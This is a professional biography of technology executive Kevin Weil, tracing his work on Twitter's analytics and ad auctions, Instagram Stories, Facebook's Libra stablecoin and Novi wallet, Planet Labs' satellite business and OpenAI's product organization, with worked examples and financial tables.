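# Kevin Weil: a professional biography, from Twitter and Instagram to OpenAI and Warp Sciences

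## From physics to running product at Twitter and Instagram, to 2018

Kevin Weil is an American technology executive who has spent most of his career deciding what large internet companies build. He trained as a physicist, joined Twitter as a data scientist in 2009, and went on to run product at Twitter, at Instagram and at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In October 2026 he launched Warp Sciences, which is building an automated chemistry laboratory. His main jobs, in order:

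- Twitter, 2009 to January 2016: data scientist, then head of analytics, of revenue products and finally of all product.
- Instagram, 2016 to 2018: head of product.
- Facebook, 2018 to 2021: co-founder of the digital currency Libra and head of product at Novi, the subsidiary that was to offer a wallet for it.
- Planet Labs, a satellite imaging company, 2021 to 2024: president of product and business.
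- OpenAI, June 2024 to April 2026: chief product officer, then from September 2025 head of OpenAI for Science, a unit meant to speed up research with AI.
- Warp Sciences, since October 2026.

A head of product, sometimes called a chief product officer, decides what a company builds for its users and in what order. Engineers write the software and salespeople sell it, and both usually report to somebody else. The job is hard to judge from outside because the founder and the heads of product, engineering and sales can all claim a share of nearly anything that goes well. The problem applies to both Twitter and Instagram, because Weil's own biographies rely heavily on how much the two companies grew while he was there.

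### Physics and the first data jobs

Weil graduated summa cum laude in mathematics and physics from Harvard, according to *Kevin Weil*, a profile by The Nature Conservancy, the environmental charity on whose board he sits. He then started a doctorate in theoretical particle physics at Stanford, with a place at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, and left with a master's degree. (Twitter's leadership page from July 2014 calls it an M.A.; later biographies call it an M.S.) He was cheerful about quitting. "There's a whole subculture of PhD dropouts," he said in SiliconANGLE's *Twitter Analytics Lead Kevin Weil Inside theCube* (2010), an interview at a conference on large-scale data.

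Besides a spell at Microsoft Research, Weil had two jobs before Twitter. At Tropos Networks, which built wireless networks for cities, he analyzed gigabytes of network data with scripts in the programming language Perl. He then became the first employee of Cooliris, a web media startup, where he worked on user growth and advertising analysis. The data there ran to terabytes, a thousand times more, and his Perl tools stopped working. He told SiliconANGLE that many people with his background came to Hadoop this way. Hadoop is free software that spreads data and calculations over many ordinary computers.

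### Twitter's data, and then its ads

Weil brought that experience to Twitter in 2009, when by his own account the company had about 40 employees. He was soon leading its analytics team. High Scalability's *Twitter’s Plan to Analyze 100 Billion Tweets*, a write-up of a talk he gave in 2010, lists the questions the team wanted to answer. Some were about infrastructure, such as how many requests Twitter served in a day. Others were about the product, such as which features get users hooked, how mobile users behave differently, and which new features worked.

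By October 2010 Twitter was taking in 12 terabytes of data a day. The team stored it in Hadoop and queried it with Pig, a tool for writing complex queries without programming each calculation from scratch. The data's format was a less obvious problem, because each tweet had 12 fields, some with their own internal structure, and new features kept changing them. The team chose Protocol Buffers, a compact format from Google that let engineers add or remove a field without changing software already in use. It also let them automatically generate much of the code they had been writing by hand for each new type of data.

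Weil liked that Hadoop could handle ten times more data with more machines and no new code. A job could take three or four minutes, which was fine for analysis but too slow for showing users their latest tweets, so Twitter used other systems for that. He seems to have been proudest that Twitter's product marketing staff, who could "hardly write code," ran their own queries every day.

Weil later moved to the revenue products group, which designed what Twitter sold to advertisers. Its main product was the Promoted Tweet, a tweet that an advertiser pays to place in the timelines of people who don't follow its account. Twitter labels it as promoted, and users can reply to it or retweet it like any other. According to Twitter's *Form S-1* (2013), the filing that registered its shares for public sale, advertisers paid only when a user engaged with the ad by clicking a link, expanding the tweet,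 replying, favoriting it, retweeting it or following the account. Advertisers paid nothing for the additional people a retweet reached.

Twitter sold ad space in the moment after a user refreshed the timeline. Lu and Pandey (2015), in *Ads Selection At Twitter*, describe three stages. First, targeting picked out the ads whose advertisers wanted to reach that kind of user. Second, a statistical model predicted how likely the user was to engage with each ad. Third, Twitter ran an auction that used both the predictions and the bids.

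Suppose three advertisers are after the same user. In the textbook version of such an auction, each ad's score is its bid multiplied by the predicted chance of engagement, which is what Twitter could expect to earn from showing it once at the full bid. (Twitter's real formula had other parameters too.)

| Advertiser | Bid per engagement | Predicted chance of engagement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
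| A | $2.00 | 1% | 2.0 cents |
| B | $1.00 | 3% | 3.0 cents |
| C | $1.50 | 1% | 1.5 cents |

B wins with the lowest bid because this user is most likely to engage with its ad. In a second-price auction, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, so B pays A's score divided by B's own chance of engagement. That is 2.0 cents divided by 0.03, or about 67 cents, rather than the full dollar it bid. If the user scrolls past, B pays nothing. When two ads are equally attractive, the winner pays just over the runner-up's bid. In an example from *Bidding and auctions FAQs*, a current help page of X (formerly Twitter), an advertiser who bids $1.40 beats an otherwise identical $1.00 bid and pays $1.01.

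The auction depended on accurate predictions. If B's true chance of engagement were 1% instead of 3%, Twitter would have earned a third of what it expected from the slot. *Click-through Prediction for Advertising in Twitter Timeline* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2015) explains why good predictions were hard to make. A search engine can learn from everyone who types the same query, but no two Twitter timelines are alike and none repeats. If the predictions were too low, no ad would win, and if they were too high, users would see ads that annoyed them. Twitter allowed the auction to end with no winner because it believed a badly matched ad would do it more harm in the long run than an empty slot.

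Twitter's S-1 gives its advertising revenue for the early years:

| Period | Advertising revenue | Share of total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $7.3 million | 26% |
| 2011 | $77.7 million | 73% |
| 2012 | $269.4 million | 85% |
| First half of 2013 | $221.4 million | 87% |

Weil was still leading analytics in late October 2010, so the first row reflects other people's work. The growth after that came from a higher volume of ad engagements. In the first half of 2013, users engaged with ads more than five times as often as a year before, while the average price of an engagement fell by 59%, so advertising revenue slightly more than doubled.

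Twitter's revenue kept rising after the company went public. Total revenue grew 58% to $2.2 billion in 2015, according to exchange4media's *Twitter reports negative MAUs, ad revenue up 48% in Q4'15*, which implies about $1.4 billion for 2014. Next TV's *Twitter Struggles for Growth* puts advertising revenue for the last quarter of 2015 at $641 million, up 48%, which implies about $433 million for the same quarter of 2014. That is nearly twice Twitter's ad revenue for the first half of 2013. The growth again came from volume. AnimationXpress' *FY-2015* reported that ad engagements grew 153% and their average cost fell 41%, mostly because Twitter had switched to autoplay video.

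Weil had a large part in this, as did several others. According to Twitter's 2014 leadership page, Adam Bain was in charge of making money worldwide and rolling out the advertising platform, and Alex Roetter was in charge of engineering. The page credits the introduction of Promoted Tweets to the leadership of Dick Costolo, the chief executive. Yue Lu led a separate team for the prediction system.

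### The fifth product head in five years

At the end of October 2014 Costolo put Weil in charge of the consumer product as well, the part ordinary users see. He was the fifth person to run product in five years, according to Business Standard's *Twitter appoints new head of product* (2014). His predecessor, Daniel Graf, had come from Google Maps and held the job for about six months. An unnamed source in Business Insider's *After Just Six Months On The Job, Twitter's Head Of Product Is Demoted* explained that Costolo wanted new features to come out faster, and that Weil knew the company and its head of engineering well. When asked why Weil hadn't got the job when Graf did, the source had no answer.

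The promotion moved him from advertising, which was booming, to the service itself, which new users found baffling. They had to find accounts to follow, learn terms such as "retweet" and "mention", and read a timeline that showed the newest tweets first, regardless of quality. In *The growth formula*, an interview with Casey Newton that The Verge published in July 2015, Weil said that devoted users had spent years choosing whom to follow, and that the next 500 million people weren't going to put in that time.

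His team began to change the timeline. "While You Were Away", which put the best tweets a user had missed at the top, was the first break with newest-first order. The Instant Timeline used new users' address books and their answers to a few questions about their interests to show them a full page of tweets within about 30 seconds of signing up. Twitter also introduced a new home page for people without accounts. Weil had high hopes for these visitors because more than 500 million people a month came to Twitter without logging in, compared with about 300 million who logged in. The team also improved the tools for reporting abuse. When Newton asked for data on whether those tools had helped, Weil offered none and said that publishing his measures would teach abusers how to get around them.

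The big project of that year was called Lightning. According to Fortune's (2015) retelling of Weil's description, a new button in the middle of the app's home row would open a screen of current events, some scheduled, like the Grammys, and some breaking, like an earthquake. A team of editors under Katie Jacobs Stanton, Twitter's head of media, would pick tweets, photos and videos for each event by hand, and everybody in a given place would see the same selection. A user could also follow an event instead of a person, and the best tweets about it would appear in the home timeline until it ended.

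Twitter released Lightning in October 2015 under the name Moments, just as its co-founder Jack Dorsey became permanent chief executive in place of Costolo. *Twitter's Moment*, in the analyst newsletter Stratechery, predicted that the summer of 2015 would be the company's low point. In Engadget's *Twitter's goal for the next year is to be simpler and easier to use* (2015), Weil said the company would spend the next 12 months continuing to make Twitter simpler for casual users. Late that year Twitter also replaced the star used to mark favorite tweets with a heart, reasoning that a heart means the same thing everywhere, according to Social Media Today.

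None of this quickly revived user growth. Monthly users had grown 20% in 2014, to 288 million, according to Fortune (2015). They grew 9% in 2015, but in the last quarter, the first with Moments, the total stayed at 320 million, Fortune (2016) reported. Excluding people who used Twitter only by text message, it fell from 307 million to 305 million, though Twitter pointed out that it had made up the loss in January. One quarter is a short trial for a new product, and nobody can say what would have happened without Moments. But Twitter had made user growth the measure of Weil's job, and by that measure his 15 months went badly.

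Weil left less than four months into the 12 months of simplifying. Late on January 24, 2016, Dorsey announced on Twitter that Weil, Stanton, Roetter and the head of human resources, Brian Schipper, were all leaving. The share price had fallen by almost half since Dorsey's return, according to Fortune's *Jack Dorsey Confirms 4 Twitter Execs Are Leaving* (2016). Weil seems to have left by choice, despite early rumors that Dorsey had pushed the four out. Engadget's *Twitter's product head is jumping to Instagram* (2016) reported that Instagram had been trying to recruit him since the year before and that he had accepted its offer well before the news broke. Twitter didn't replace him until December, when it hired Keith Coleman, its fifth product chief since 2014 according to *Twitter Finally Hires a VP of Product* (Kokalitcheva, 2016).

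Weil's own account of these years appears in The Org's *Kevin Weil*, a biography from his time at Facebook. It says he helped Twitter grow from 40 to 4,000 people, from nothing to $2 billion in revenue, and to over 300 million users. The figures are sound. Twitter counted 3,860 employees in June 2016, a few months after he left, and the revenue and user numbers match what it told investors. "Helped" is also fair. The biography omits that Twitter lost $521 million in 2015, according to Fortune, and that most of the growth in users came before he ran the product they used.

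### Instagram and the Stories format

Weil started at Instagram in March 2016, reporting to Kevin Systrom, who had founded the company with Mike Krieger and sold it to Facebook in 2012. Weil took over from Peter Deng, who had moved to Oculus, Facebook's virtual reality company. Systrom was rebuilding his top team and had already hired Ian Spalter from YouTube to run design and James Everingham from Yahoo to run engineering. Systrom wanted them to get people, especially younger people, to post more, according to South China Morning Post's *Meet the man who helped Facebook trump Snapchat*.

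The month Weil arrived, Instagram announced that its feed would stop showing posts newest first. Software would instead rank them by how likely a user was to be interested, taking into account the user's relationship with the person posting and how recent the post was. Instagram argued that people were missing about 70% of the posts in their feeds. Weil had made the same diagnosis at Twitter, but given the date, others at Instagram must have reached it before he came.

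A ranked feed helped people who looked at photos, but the larger worry was that people were afraid to post them. Weil explained the problem and the team's reasoning in a May 2017 talk at Stanford, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Sharing Your Social Story* (2017). Instagram had begun as a place to share anything, but as people gathered more followers, they started to compare each photo with the last one. If the last photo got 100 likes and they doubted the next one would, they didn't post it. Instagram had become a place for highlights, which made it lovely to look at, but most people have only two or three highlights a week.

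He argued that three things had to change for people to share everyday moments again. People won't post ten times a day to a shared feed, because it's rude to crowd out everyone else, so their posts should be grouped under their name for others to open if they like. Public likes make people censor themselves, so responses should be private. People also treat their profile as a portrait of themselves, so the posts should disappear. Instagram's Stories feature, launched in August 2016, combined these changes. Friends tap through a series of photos and short videos that vanish after 24 hours, and can reply only by private message.

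Snapchat had run a feature with the same name and design as Instagram Stories for years. In the Stanford talk, Weil said, almost as a punchline, that the team worked out three requirements and then noticed that Snapchat's product met them. He gave Snapchat full credit for inventing the format and said Instagram kept the name because there was no reason to call it anything else. He defended the decision by arguing that a story is a format, like the hashtag or the scrolling feed on a phone, which one company invents and everybody ends up using.

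This is good product analysis because it explains why the parts work together and why copying only one of them would have failed. It's a little too neat as history, since anyone running a photo app in 2016 was watching Snapchat closely and didn't need to work from three requirements to arrive at the format. Fortune (2017) called Instagram's version a near carbon copy and reported that Systrom, too, acknowledged borrowing from Snapchat and thought such borrowing was a natural response to competition. But Snapchat's head of product, Tom Conrad, mocked Weil in public, as Itimu reported in *Snapchat’s VP of Product Throws Shade At Instagram’s Product Head On Twitter* (2017).

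Weil told the Stanford audience that Instagram's copy, Stories, grew from zero to 200 million daily users in about eight months, and that he thought it was the fastest-growing product he had ever seen. By August 2018, Stories had 400 million users, according to The Verge. Snapchat was growing very slowly by then.

Instagram as a whole had just over 400 million monthly users when Weil joined, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Taps Ex-Twitter Exec To Head Product*, and it announced in June 2018 that it had passed a billion. His biographies use those figures and make a stronger claim than they do for Twitter, saying that he "led through an inflection point," a phrase that The Twenty Minute VC, a podcast for investors, repeats when it introduces him. The numbers are right, but Weil did not lead alone. Systrom and Krieger still ran Instagram, and in BrandKnew's *Kevin Systrom On Instagram’s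 Big Moves*, Systrom describes Stories as a big bet within his own plan for the app. *Stories, Live & Superzoom*, from the marketing site OMR, credits the idea for the feature to Robby Stein, a product director. Instagram was also growing fast before any of these changes, with Facebook's money and engineers behind it, so nobody can say how many of the extra 600 million people came for Stories. The case for Weil is narrower and fairly solid. He ran product when Instagram took a rival's best idea, he understood why the idea worked, and the launch succeeded on a scale that few products reach.

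Weil left Instagram in 2018 to help start Facebook's digital currency. Adam Mosseri was Instagram's head of product by the time Systrom and Krieger resigned that September, and VentureBeat (2018) reported that he was running the company within a week.

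## Libra, Novi and Planet Labs, 2018 to 2024

Facebook announced Libra in June 2019 as a currency that anybody with a phone could hold and send abroad as easily as a text message. An association of companies would run it, and a reserve of ordinary money would back it. A Facebook subsidiary called Calibra, renamed Novi in 2020, would build one of its wallets. Weil worked on the project for about three years and left before it ended. It never opened to the public.

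### How the currency was to work

Libra was a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer holds assets of equal value so that its price stays steady. Suppose an American user wanted to buy $100 worth at a time when one coin cost a dollar. The 2019 white paper and its companion documents set out these steps, leaving fees aside:

1. The user pays $100 through a wallet or an exchange, which gets the coins from an authorized reseller. Only resellers deal with the association directly.
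2. The reseller sends $100 to the association, which adds it to the reserve and mints (creates) 100 coins.
3. The association keeps the reserve in bank deposits and short-term government debt, in several currencies.
4. To cash out, the user sells the coins to a reseller, who returns them to the association. The association burns (destroys) them and pays out their current value from the reserve.

*The Libra reserve, discussion of background documents*, a 2019 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, noted that the association promised to mint and burn coins only when resellers asked it to. It therefore couldn't create coins at will. But the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, pointed out in *What is Libra* that the documents didn't specify who could become a reseller, even though ordinary users would need one to convert their coins back to dollars. Users would also get none of the interest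 on the reserve. If the reserve earned 2%, $100 in it would bring in $2 a year, which would go toward the association's costs and then to its investors.

Libra was unusual because its reserve combined several currencies, whereas most stablecoins track the dollar alone. Facebook gave the planned weight of each currency in a letter to a German legislator in September 2019, according to Reuters' *US dollar to be main currency underpinning Facebook's Libra*. The table applies these weights to the user's 100 coins, using invented exchange-rate changes.

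| Currency | Share of reserve | Value at purchase | Change against the dollar | Value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | 50% | $50.00 | none | $50.00 |
| Euro | 18% | $18.00 | −10% | $16.20 |
| Yen | 14% | $14.00 | +5% | $14.70 |
| Pound | 11% | $11.00 | −10% | $9.90 |
| Singapore dollar | 7% | $7.00 | none | $7.00 |
| Total | 100% | $100.00 | | $97.80 |

The American has lost $2.20 just by holding the coins, which are now worth $97.80. A German with the same 100 coins would have gained. If the euro fell from $1 to 90 cents, the coins' value rose from 100 euros to about 108.67 euros. The basket moved less than most of the currencies in it, but nobody paid rent or earned wages in that mix.

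### The network and the wallet

Libra's records were to be stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep and check together. Bitcoin lets anyone join but requires them to expend computing power. Libra would at first admit only approved members, whose computers would vote on each batch of transactions, a much faster method.

The Libra Association (2019), a Swiss nonprofit, required each member to invest at least $10 million, according to its governance paper. Every $10 million bought one vote on the council, but no founding member could have more than one vote or 1% of the total, whichever was greater. With fewer than 100 votes in total, each founding member would have one vote, however much it invested. Important decisions needed two-thirds of all votes. Facebook expected to lead through 2019 and then have one vote like every other member. The association also planned to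 open the network to anyone over time, and to give holders of the currency at least 20% of the votes by its fifth year.

Calibra was separate from Libra, and Weil spent much of 2019 explaining the difference. He compared Libra to email, where two people can write to each other without using the same provider. Calibra would be one provider, with a wallet in WhatsApp, Messenger and its own app, and rivals could build others. Its wallet would be custodial, meaning that Calibra would hold the secret keys that control the coins, so customers who forgot their passwords could still recover their money. Customers who preferred to hold their own keys could use another company's wallet, but if they lost the keys, they would lose their money.

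Fortune's *Behind the scenes of our deep dive on Libra* (2019) reported that members of Weil's Calibra team were already using unbacked Libra test coins to pay fines for coming late to meetings. "I'm kind of chronically late so I pay up all the time," Weil said.

### Who founded Libra

The best evidence of how Weil came to Libra is his own modest account. He told Martine Paris, in *Full speed ahead for Calibra, says Facebook’s Kevin Weil*, that he first heard "whispers" of the idea from Morgan Beller, who worked in corporate development at Facebook and had come from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Over lunch, she told him that Facebook needed to pursue it. He "jumped" after hearing that David Marcus, a former president of PayPal who ran Messenger, was thinking along similar lines. That was 18 months before the interview, around the end of April 2018.

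Beller and Marcus had the idea before Weil arrived. Paris calls Weil and Marcus co-creators of Libra, while The Nature Conservancy calls Weil a co-founder. Christian Catalini, an economist who worked on the currency's design, also describes himself as a co-creator. Technology companies usually give such titles to people who join when there is only an idea, and Weil qualifies by that standard. But as vice president of product at Calibra, he was in charge of the wallet, not the coin, the reserve or the association. Marcus led the whole effort, sat on the association's board and answered to Congress for it.

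### Weil's case for it

In 2019, Weil argued for Libra by comparing it to the internet. Phone companies once charged $3 to $5 a minute for international calls because there were few of them and newcomers couldn't get in. Then the internet made it almost free to move data, anybody could build on it, and Skype ended those prices. Weil told Paris that banking still looked like the old phone business. He said Libra would make it nearly free to move money, and competition would then lower prices.

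Weil wanted to start with remittances, the money that migrants send home to their families. By his figures, people sent $700 billion a year this way and paid 7% on average, or about $50 billion in fees. A worker sending $200 would pay $14 in fees. He also pointed to the 1.7 billion adults without a bank account, who could store money on a phone for free. If Libra worked, he said, it would probably be the most meaningful thing he ever did. He made the same case in a Stanford talk, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *The Vision for Libra* (2020).

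The figures show a real problem, but it's less clear that Libra would have solved it. Weil admitted that at first there would be few places to spend the coins, so most transfers would go from local currency into Libra and then into another local currency. People without bank accounts would make both exchanges at places like convenience stores. Libra would have made the transfer between them nearly free, but someone would still have had to take in and pay out cash, exchange the currencies and check identities, and those steps account for much of the cost of a remittance. Competition might have lowered those costs too, but the analogy with Skype doesn't show this, because phone calls don't have to be converted into cash.

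### The objections

Lawmakers reacted within weeks. Maxine Waters, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, asked Facebook to stop work on Libra. In July 2019 she opened the committee's hearing, *Examining Facebook’s Proposed Cryptocurrency and Its Impact on Consumers*, at which Marcus testified. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appeared before the committee in October.

Central banks worried most about monetary sovereignty, a country's control over its own money. A central bank steers the economy largely through interest rates on its own currency, which works less well if people save and pay in something else. Facebook's services had 2.7 billion users, so people could switch quickly. Weil replied that Libra would complement existing currencies, and that he didn't expect anyone to pay taxes or even salaries in it. In its response to the G7 group of rich countries, the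 Libra Association (2019) added that wallets would have to obey local rules, including limits on moving money abroad.

Weil's reply works for the United States, where few people want to escape the dollar, but it's much weaker for a country with high inflation. He was offering everyone with a phone "a stable store of value", and people whose savings lose a third of their worth each year would have good reason to take it. The more Libra succeeded as he hoped, the more it would have weakened currencies like theirs.

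In response to concerns about money laundering, Weil said that exchanges, cash agents and custodial wallets are regulated businesses that must check their customers' identities wherever local law requires it. This covered Calibra but not people who held their own keys. Weil said their transactions would be about as private as Bitcoin's, which are publicly visible but under a pseudonym.

Privacy was the hardest objection for Facebook to answer, because US regulators had fined it $5 billion that July for breaking earlier promises about users' data. Weil said that Calibra would keep financial data apart from social data and wouldn't use it to target ads, and that his team was working to build these limits into the code. He accepted that some people would never believe this. "It's OK to not use Calibra," he said at the Web Summit conference in Portugal, according to The Fintech Times' *Calibra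 Boss Acknowledges Facebook Privacy Concerns*, and he urged the audience to build alternatives. His answer was disarming and consistent with how the network was meant to work, but most people use whatever is already in their messaging app, so Facebook's wallet would have started with a large advantage.

### From Libra to Diem, and the sale

The project had 28 founding members in June 2019 and 21 by mid-October. On October 8, Senators Sherrod Brown and Brian Schatz wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that if they took part, they could expect close scrutiny of "all payment activities", not only those involving Libra. All three dropped out within a week, as did eBay, Booking Holdings and Mercado Pago. Paris attributes the departures to the senators' threats. The threats surely mattered, though PayPal had quit on October 4, before the letter. The companies that left included those that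 knew the most about payments.

Two weeks later, Weil told Paris, "It's going great," and compared the resistance to what radio, cars and even bicycles had faced. He expected the wallet to be ready later in 2020.

Instead, the Libra Association redesigned the currency. Its *White Paper v2.0*, published in April 2020, made four changes in response to regulators. It added coins tied to a single currency, strengthened the checks against crime, dropped the plan to open the network to anybody and added protections for the reserve. With a dollar coin, the American in the earlier example would put in $100 and get $100 back, whatever the euro did. The basket coin remained in the plan as a combination of the single-currency coins. These large concessions made Libra safer and more ordinary, because a dollar coin that only approved companies could run was much closer to what banks and card networks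 already offered.

On December 1, 2020 the project changed its name to Diem, as the Diem Association's *Economics and the Reserve* (2020) records. Weil left a few months later. In May 2021 Diem withdrew its application for a Swiss license and moved to the United States, where Silvergate, a California bank, was to issue its dollar coin. Novi opened a small trial that October, using a coin from Paxos because Diem still had none. At the end of January 2022 Diem sold its technology to Silvergate for about $182 million in cash and shares. Meta, formerly Facebook, shut Novi that September. Silvergate wrote off the Diem technology within a year of buying it and began closing down in March 2023.

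In a November 2024 post on X, Marcus called the end of Diem "100% a political kill". He wrote that the project had dealt with every legal objection by the spring of 2021, and that Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, was ready to allow a limited launch. By his account, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen then told Powell that approval would be political suicide, and the Federal Reserve's lawyers ended the project by calling the banks involved to say they were not comfortable with a launch.

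Some of the record supports Marcus. Stuart Levey, Diem's chief executive and a former Treasury official, said when the sale was announced that federal regulators had praised the project's design but made clear that it couldn't go ahead. The senators' letter of 2019 also shows that politicians were willing to threaten a company's other business to stop the project. But Marcus led the project that failed, and he acknowledged that he wasn't in the room with Yellen and Powell. Some objections also remained. In November 2021 a group of US regulators led by the Treasury warned that a stablecoin joined to a large commercial company could concentrate too much economic power. No change to the reserve could fix that, because the objection was about Facebook. European governments also had their own reasons for opposing Libra. Marcus is probably right that officials stopped Diem without a specific law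 to point to, but his claim that they had no good reason is much less convincing.

### Photographing the Earth every day

Weil next joined Planet Labs, which already had a product and paying customers. The company, founded by three NASA scientists in 2010, photographs the Earth's land every day and sells access to the images. Traditional imaging satellites are large, expensive and few, and operators point them at places customers request. Planet built small satellites, roughly the size of a shoebox at first, and launched them in groups.

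The small satellites mostly don't need aiming. They circle close to the poles in about an hour and a half, photographing the strip of ground below, while the Earth turns underneath. At the equator it turns about 2,600 kilometers per orbit, so a lone satellite would leave a huge gap between one strip and the next. If each strip is 25 kilometers wide, it takes a little over 100 satellites, following one another in a line, to fill the gap. Planet had about 200 satellites in early 2022, including a few larger ones that customers could direct at a particular spot, and had just launched 44 more. Together they took over 3 million images a day. (Clouds still get in the way.)

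Planet sells most of this by subscription. The satellites photograph a field in Iowa whether or not anybody has ordered it, so Planet can sell the same picture to an insurer, a bank and a government at little extra cost. Customers also get the archive, which lets them see what has changed. The reinsurer Swiss Re used Planet's data to insure farmers against drought, and the Dutch bank Rabobank used it to assess loans to smallholders.

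Weil started at Planet Labs in April 2021 as president of product and business. He oversaw product, software engineering, sales and marketing, according to the company's *Preparing to Scale, Planet Welcomes Kevin Weil as President, Product and Business*. The job was broader than his roles at Twitter and Instagram because he was now responsible for selling the product as well as deciding what it should be. He soon brought in new managers, including Nate Gonzalez to run the platform product, as he announced in *Planet Expands Product and Corporate Development Leadership*, and later appointed Planet's first chief customer officer.

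Planet went public in December 2021 by merging with dMY Technology Group IV, a shell company that had listed on the stock exchange to find a merger partner. The deal and an accompanying private share sale raised over $590 million, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Reports Financial Results for Fourth Quarter and Full Year* (2022).

The table covers the three financial years that roughly match Weil's time there. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.

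| Year to January 31 | Revenue | Growth | Gross margin | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $131.2 million | 16% | 37% | $137.1 million |
| 2023 | $191.3 million | 46% | 49% | $162.0 million |
| 2024 | $220.7 million | 15% | 51% | $140.5 million |

Planet's growth rose in the middle year, and its revenue exceeded the $170 million to $190 million it had told investors to expect. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022 and made the value of daily satellite pictures obvious to governments, so it's hard to separate the effect of Weil's work from the effect of the war. Growth then fell back to about its rate when he arrived. Customers rose from 770 to 1,018 between January 2022 and January 2024, and subscriptions and similar recurring contracts made up more than 90% of the business throughout.

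The margins show that selling one picture many times was working. Revenue rose by $89 million over those two years, while the direct cost of the service rose by only $25 million. But spending on research, sales and administration rose by $106 million, more than revenue did. Over the three years Planet lost about 81 cents for every dollar of revenue, and it began cutting jobs in August 2023. Weil shares responsibility for that with Will Marshall, the chief executive, and Ashley Johnson, who ran finance and operations. Revenue kept rising after he left, to $308 million in the year to January 2026, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Reports Financial Results for Fourth Quarter and Full Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

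Weil's employment at Planet Labs ended on May 6, 2024. The same day he became an adviser to Planet Labs Federal, the subsidiary that works with the US government, and joined its board. Planet Labs' *Advisory Agreement* (2024) set a 12-month term and an award of $100,000 in shares, subject to the parent company's approval and payable in quarterly installments. Either side could end the agreement at any time, and he couldn't work for a competitor while it lasted. Seven weeks later Planet Labs (2024) announced that it would cut about 180 more jobs, or 17% of its staff. By then OpenAI had hired Weil as chief product officer.

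## Chief product officer of OpenAI, 2024 to 2025

On June 10, 2024, OpenAI announced that it had hired Weil as chief product officer and Sarah Friar, a former head of the neighborhood network Nextdoor, as chief financial officer. Friar would ensure funding for research and growth, and Weil would lead the team that turned the research into products for consumers, developers and businesses, according to OpenAI (2024). Like Instagram when Weil joined it, ChatGPT was already growing fast. It was a year and a half old, and OpenAI counted hundreds of millions of consumers among its users.

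Weil used to call his friend Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for advice whenever he was between jobs. Before Weil went to Planet Labs, Altman had introduced him to nuclear fusion companies, and Weil almost joined one. When Weil called again, Altman suggested OpenAI. Weil met a few people there and thought, "I will work for free," as he recalled in *Open AI Insider on GPT-5, AGI & the Great AI Race* (2025), an interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis and the investor Dave Blundin.

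Weil's job covered ChatGPT and the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Mark Chen led research, and Greg Brockman was in charge of data centers and computing power. The division between product and research was loose. Some researchers pursued ideas that might never reach a customer, while others worked alongside engineers and designers to train models for what customers needed. Weil thought OpenAI's best products came from this collaboration.

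### What OpenAI released

These are the main releases between Weil's arrival and his move to the company's science unit in September 2025:

| Date | Product | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2024 | o1-preview | A "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers |
| October 31, 2024 | ChatGPT search | Answers drawn from the current web, with links |
| December 9, 2024 | Sora | Video from a written description |
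| January 23, 2025 | Operator | An agent that uses a web browser to fill in forms and place orders |
| February 2, 2025 | Deep research | An agent that reads many sources and writes a long report |
| March 25, 2025 | Image generation in GPT-4o | Pictures made by the chat model itself |
| April 16, 2025 | o3 and o4-mini | Stronger reasoning models that could also use tools |
| May 16, 2025 | Codex | A coding agent that works on several tasks at once |
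| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | Quick answers and reasoning combined in one system |

OpenAI reported 200 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2024. Weil put the number at 700 million a year later.

According to a 2026 speaker biography on Cisco's *Discovery & AI*, Weil led the teams that turned OpenAI's models into ChatGPT, Codex and the API. That's a reasonable description, as long as it isn't taken to mean that he invented them. ChatGPT predated his arrival, and the reasoning models came from the research side. The best evidence of his own contribution is how he wanted products built, which he explained at length in two interviews.

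Weil did accept blame for OpenAI's model names, and told Diamandis that the company deserved to be mocked for them. At one point OpenAI offered both o4-mini and 4o-mini, two different models, and left users to choose. He said the first reasoning model was good at hard scientific problems but a poor choice for relationship advice or a quick fact about a Holy Roman Emperor. Releasing it separately was faster than waiting to merge it with the everyday model, and let OpenAI see how people used it. GPT-5 later combined the two kinds of model, but Weil expected OpenAI to release more separate models in the same way.

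### Building for the next model

At OpenAI, Weil could no longer plan a feature knowing what computers were able to do, as he could at Twitter and Instagram. In a November 2024 conversation with Mike Krieger, the Instagram co-founder who was by then chief product officer of the rival lab Anthropic, he said that computers learned to do something entirely new every two months (Recall, *A conversation with Kevin Weil (OpenAI CPO), Mike Krieger (Anthropic CPO)*, 2024).

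Weil's answer was to design for the next model. Lenny's Newsletter's *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*, the page for an April 2025 podcast interview, calls this "model maximalism". Suppose a startup has a product that drafts contracts, and the current model gets the hard clauses wrong. The startup could write a lot of extra software, called scaffolding, to catch those errors. Weil would tell it to leave most of that out, because a better model would arrive in a couple of months and make it pointless. For a product that barely works, his advice was "keep going because you're doing something right," as quoted in Lenny Distilled's *Build now for the AI capabilities of tomorrow*. But a company that dreads the next model is probably just working around the current one's flaws.

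The reasoning is based on how fast the models were improving. Weil said the price of using OpenAI's models had fallen about a hundredfold in two years, while the models got smarter. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for computer chips, gives only about a 2.5-fold improvement over two years if the doubling takes 18 months.

This was good advice in 2025, when models kept improving quickly. It was also convenient for OpenAI, which sells models. Weil partly acknowledged a gap in the advice when he told Diamandis that OpenAI itself didn't always know what its next model would be great at. A startup could safely bet that models would improve, but it couldn't be sure they would improve at contracts. It also couldn't be sure that OpenAI wouldn't build the same product, since Weil said the company would try to reinvent some things itself.

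Weil ran the product organization to suit this uncertainty. OpenAI had only about 25 product managers because he thought too many would produce slide decks and ideas faster than anyone could build, according to *Kevin Weil on OpenAI and the Future of AI Products*, a set of notes on the April interview. Teams could release things without waiting for a formal launch review. They planned every quarter and usually threw out much of the plan halfway through, but Weil still thought planning was useful because it made people stop and check what depended on what.

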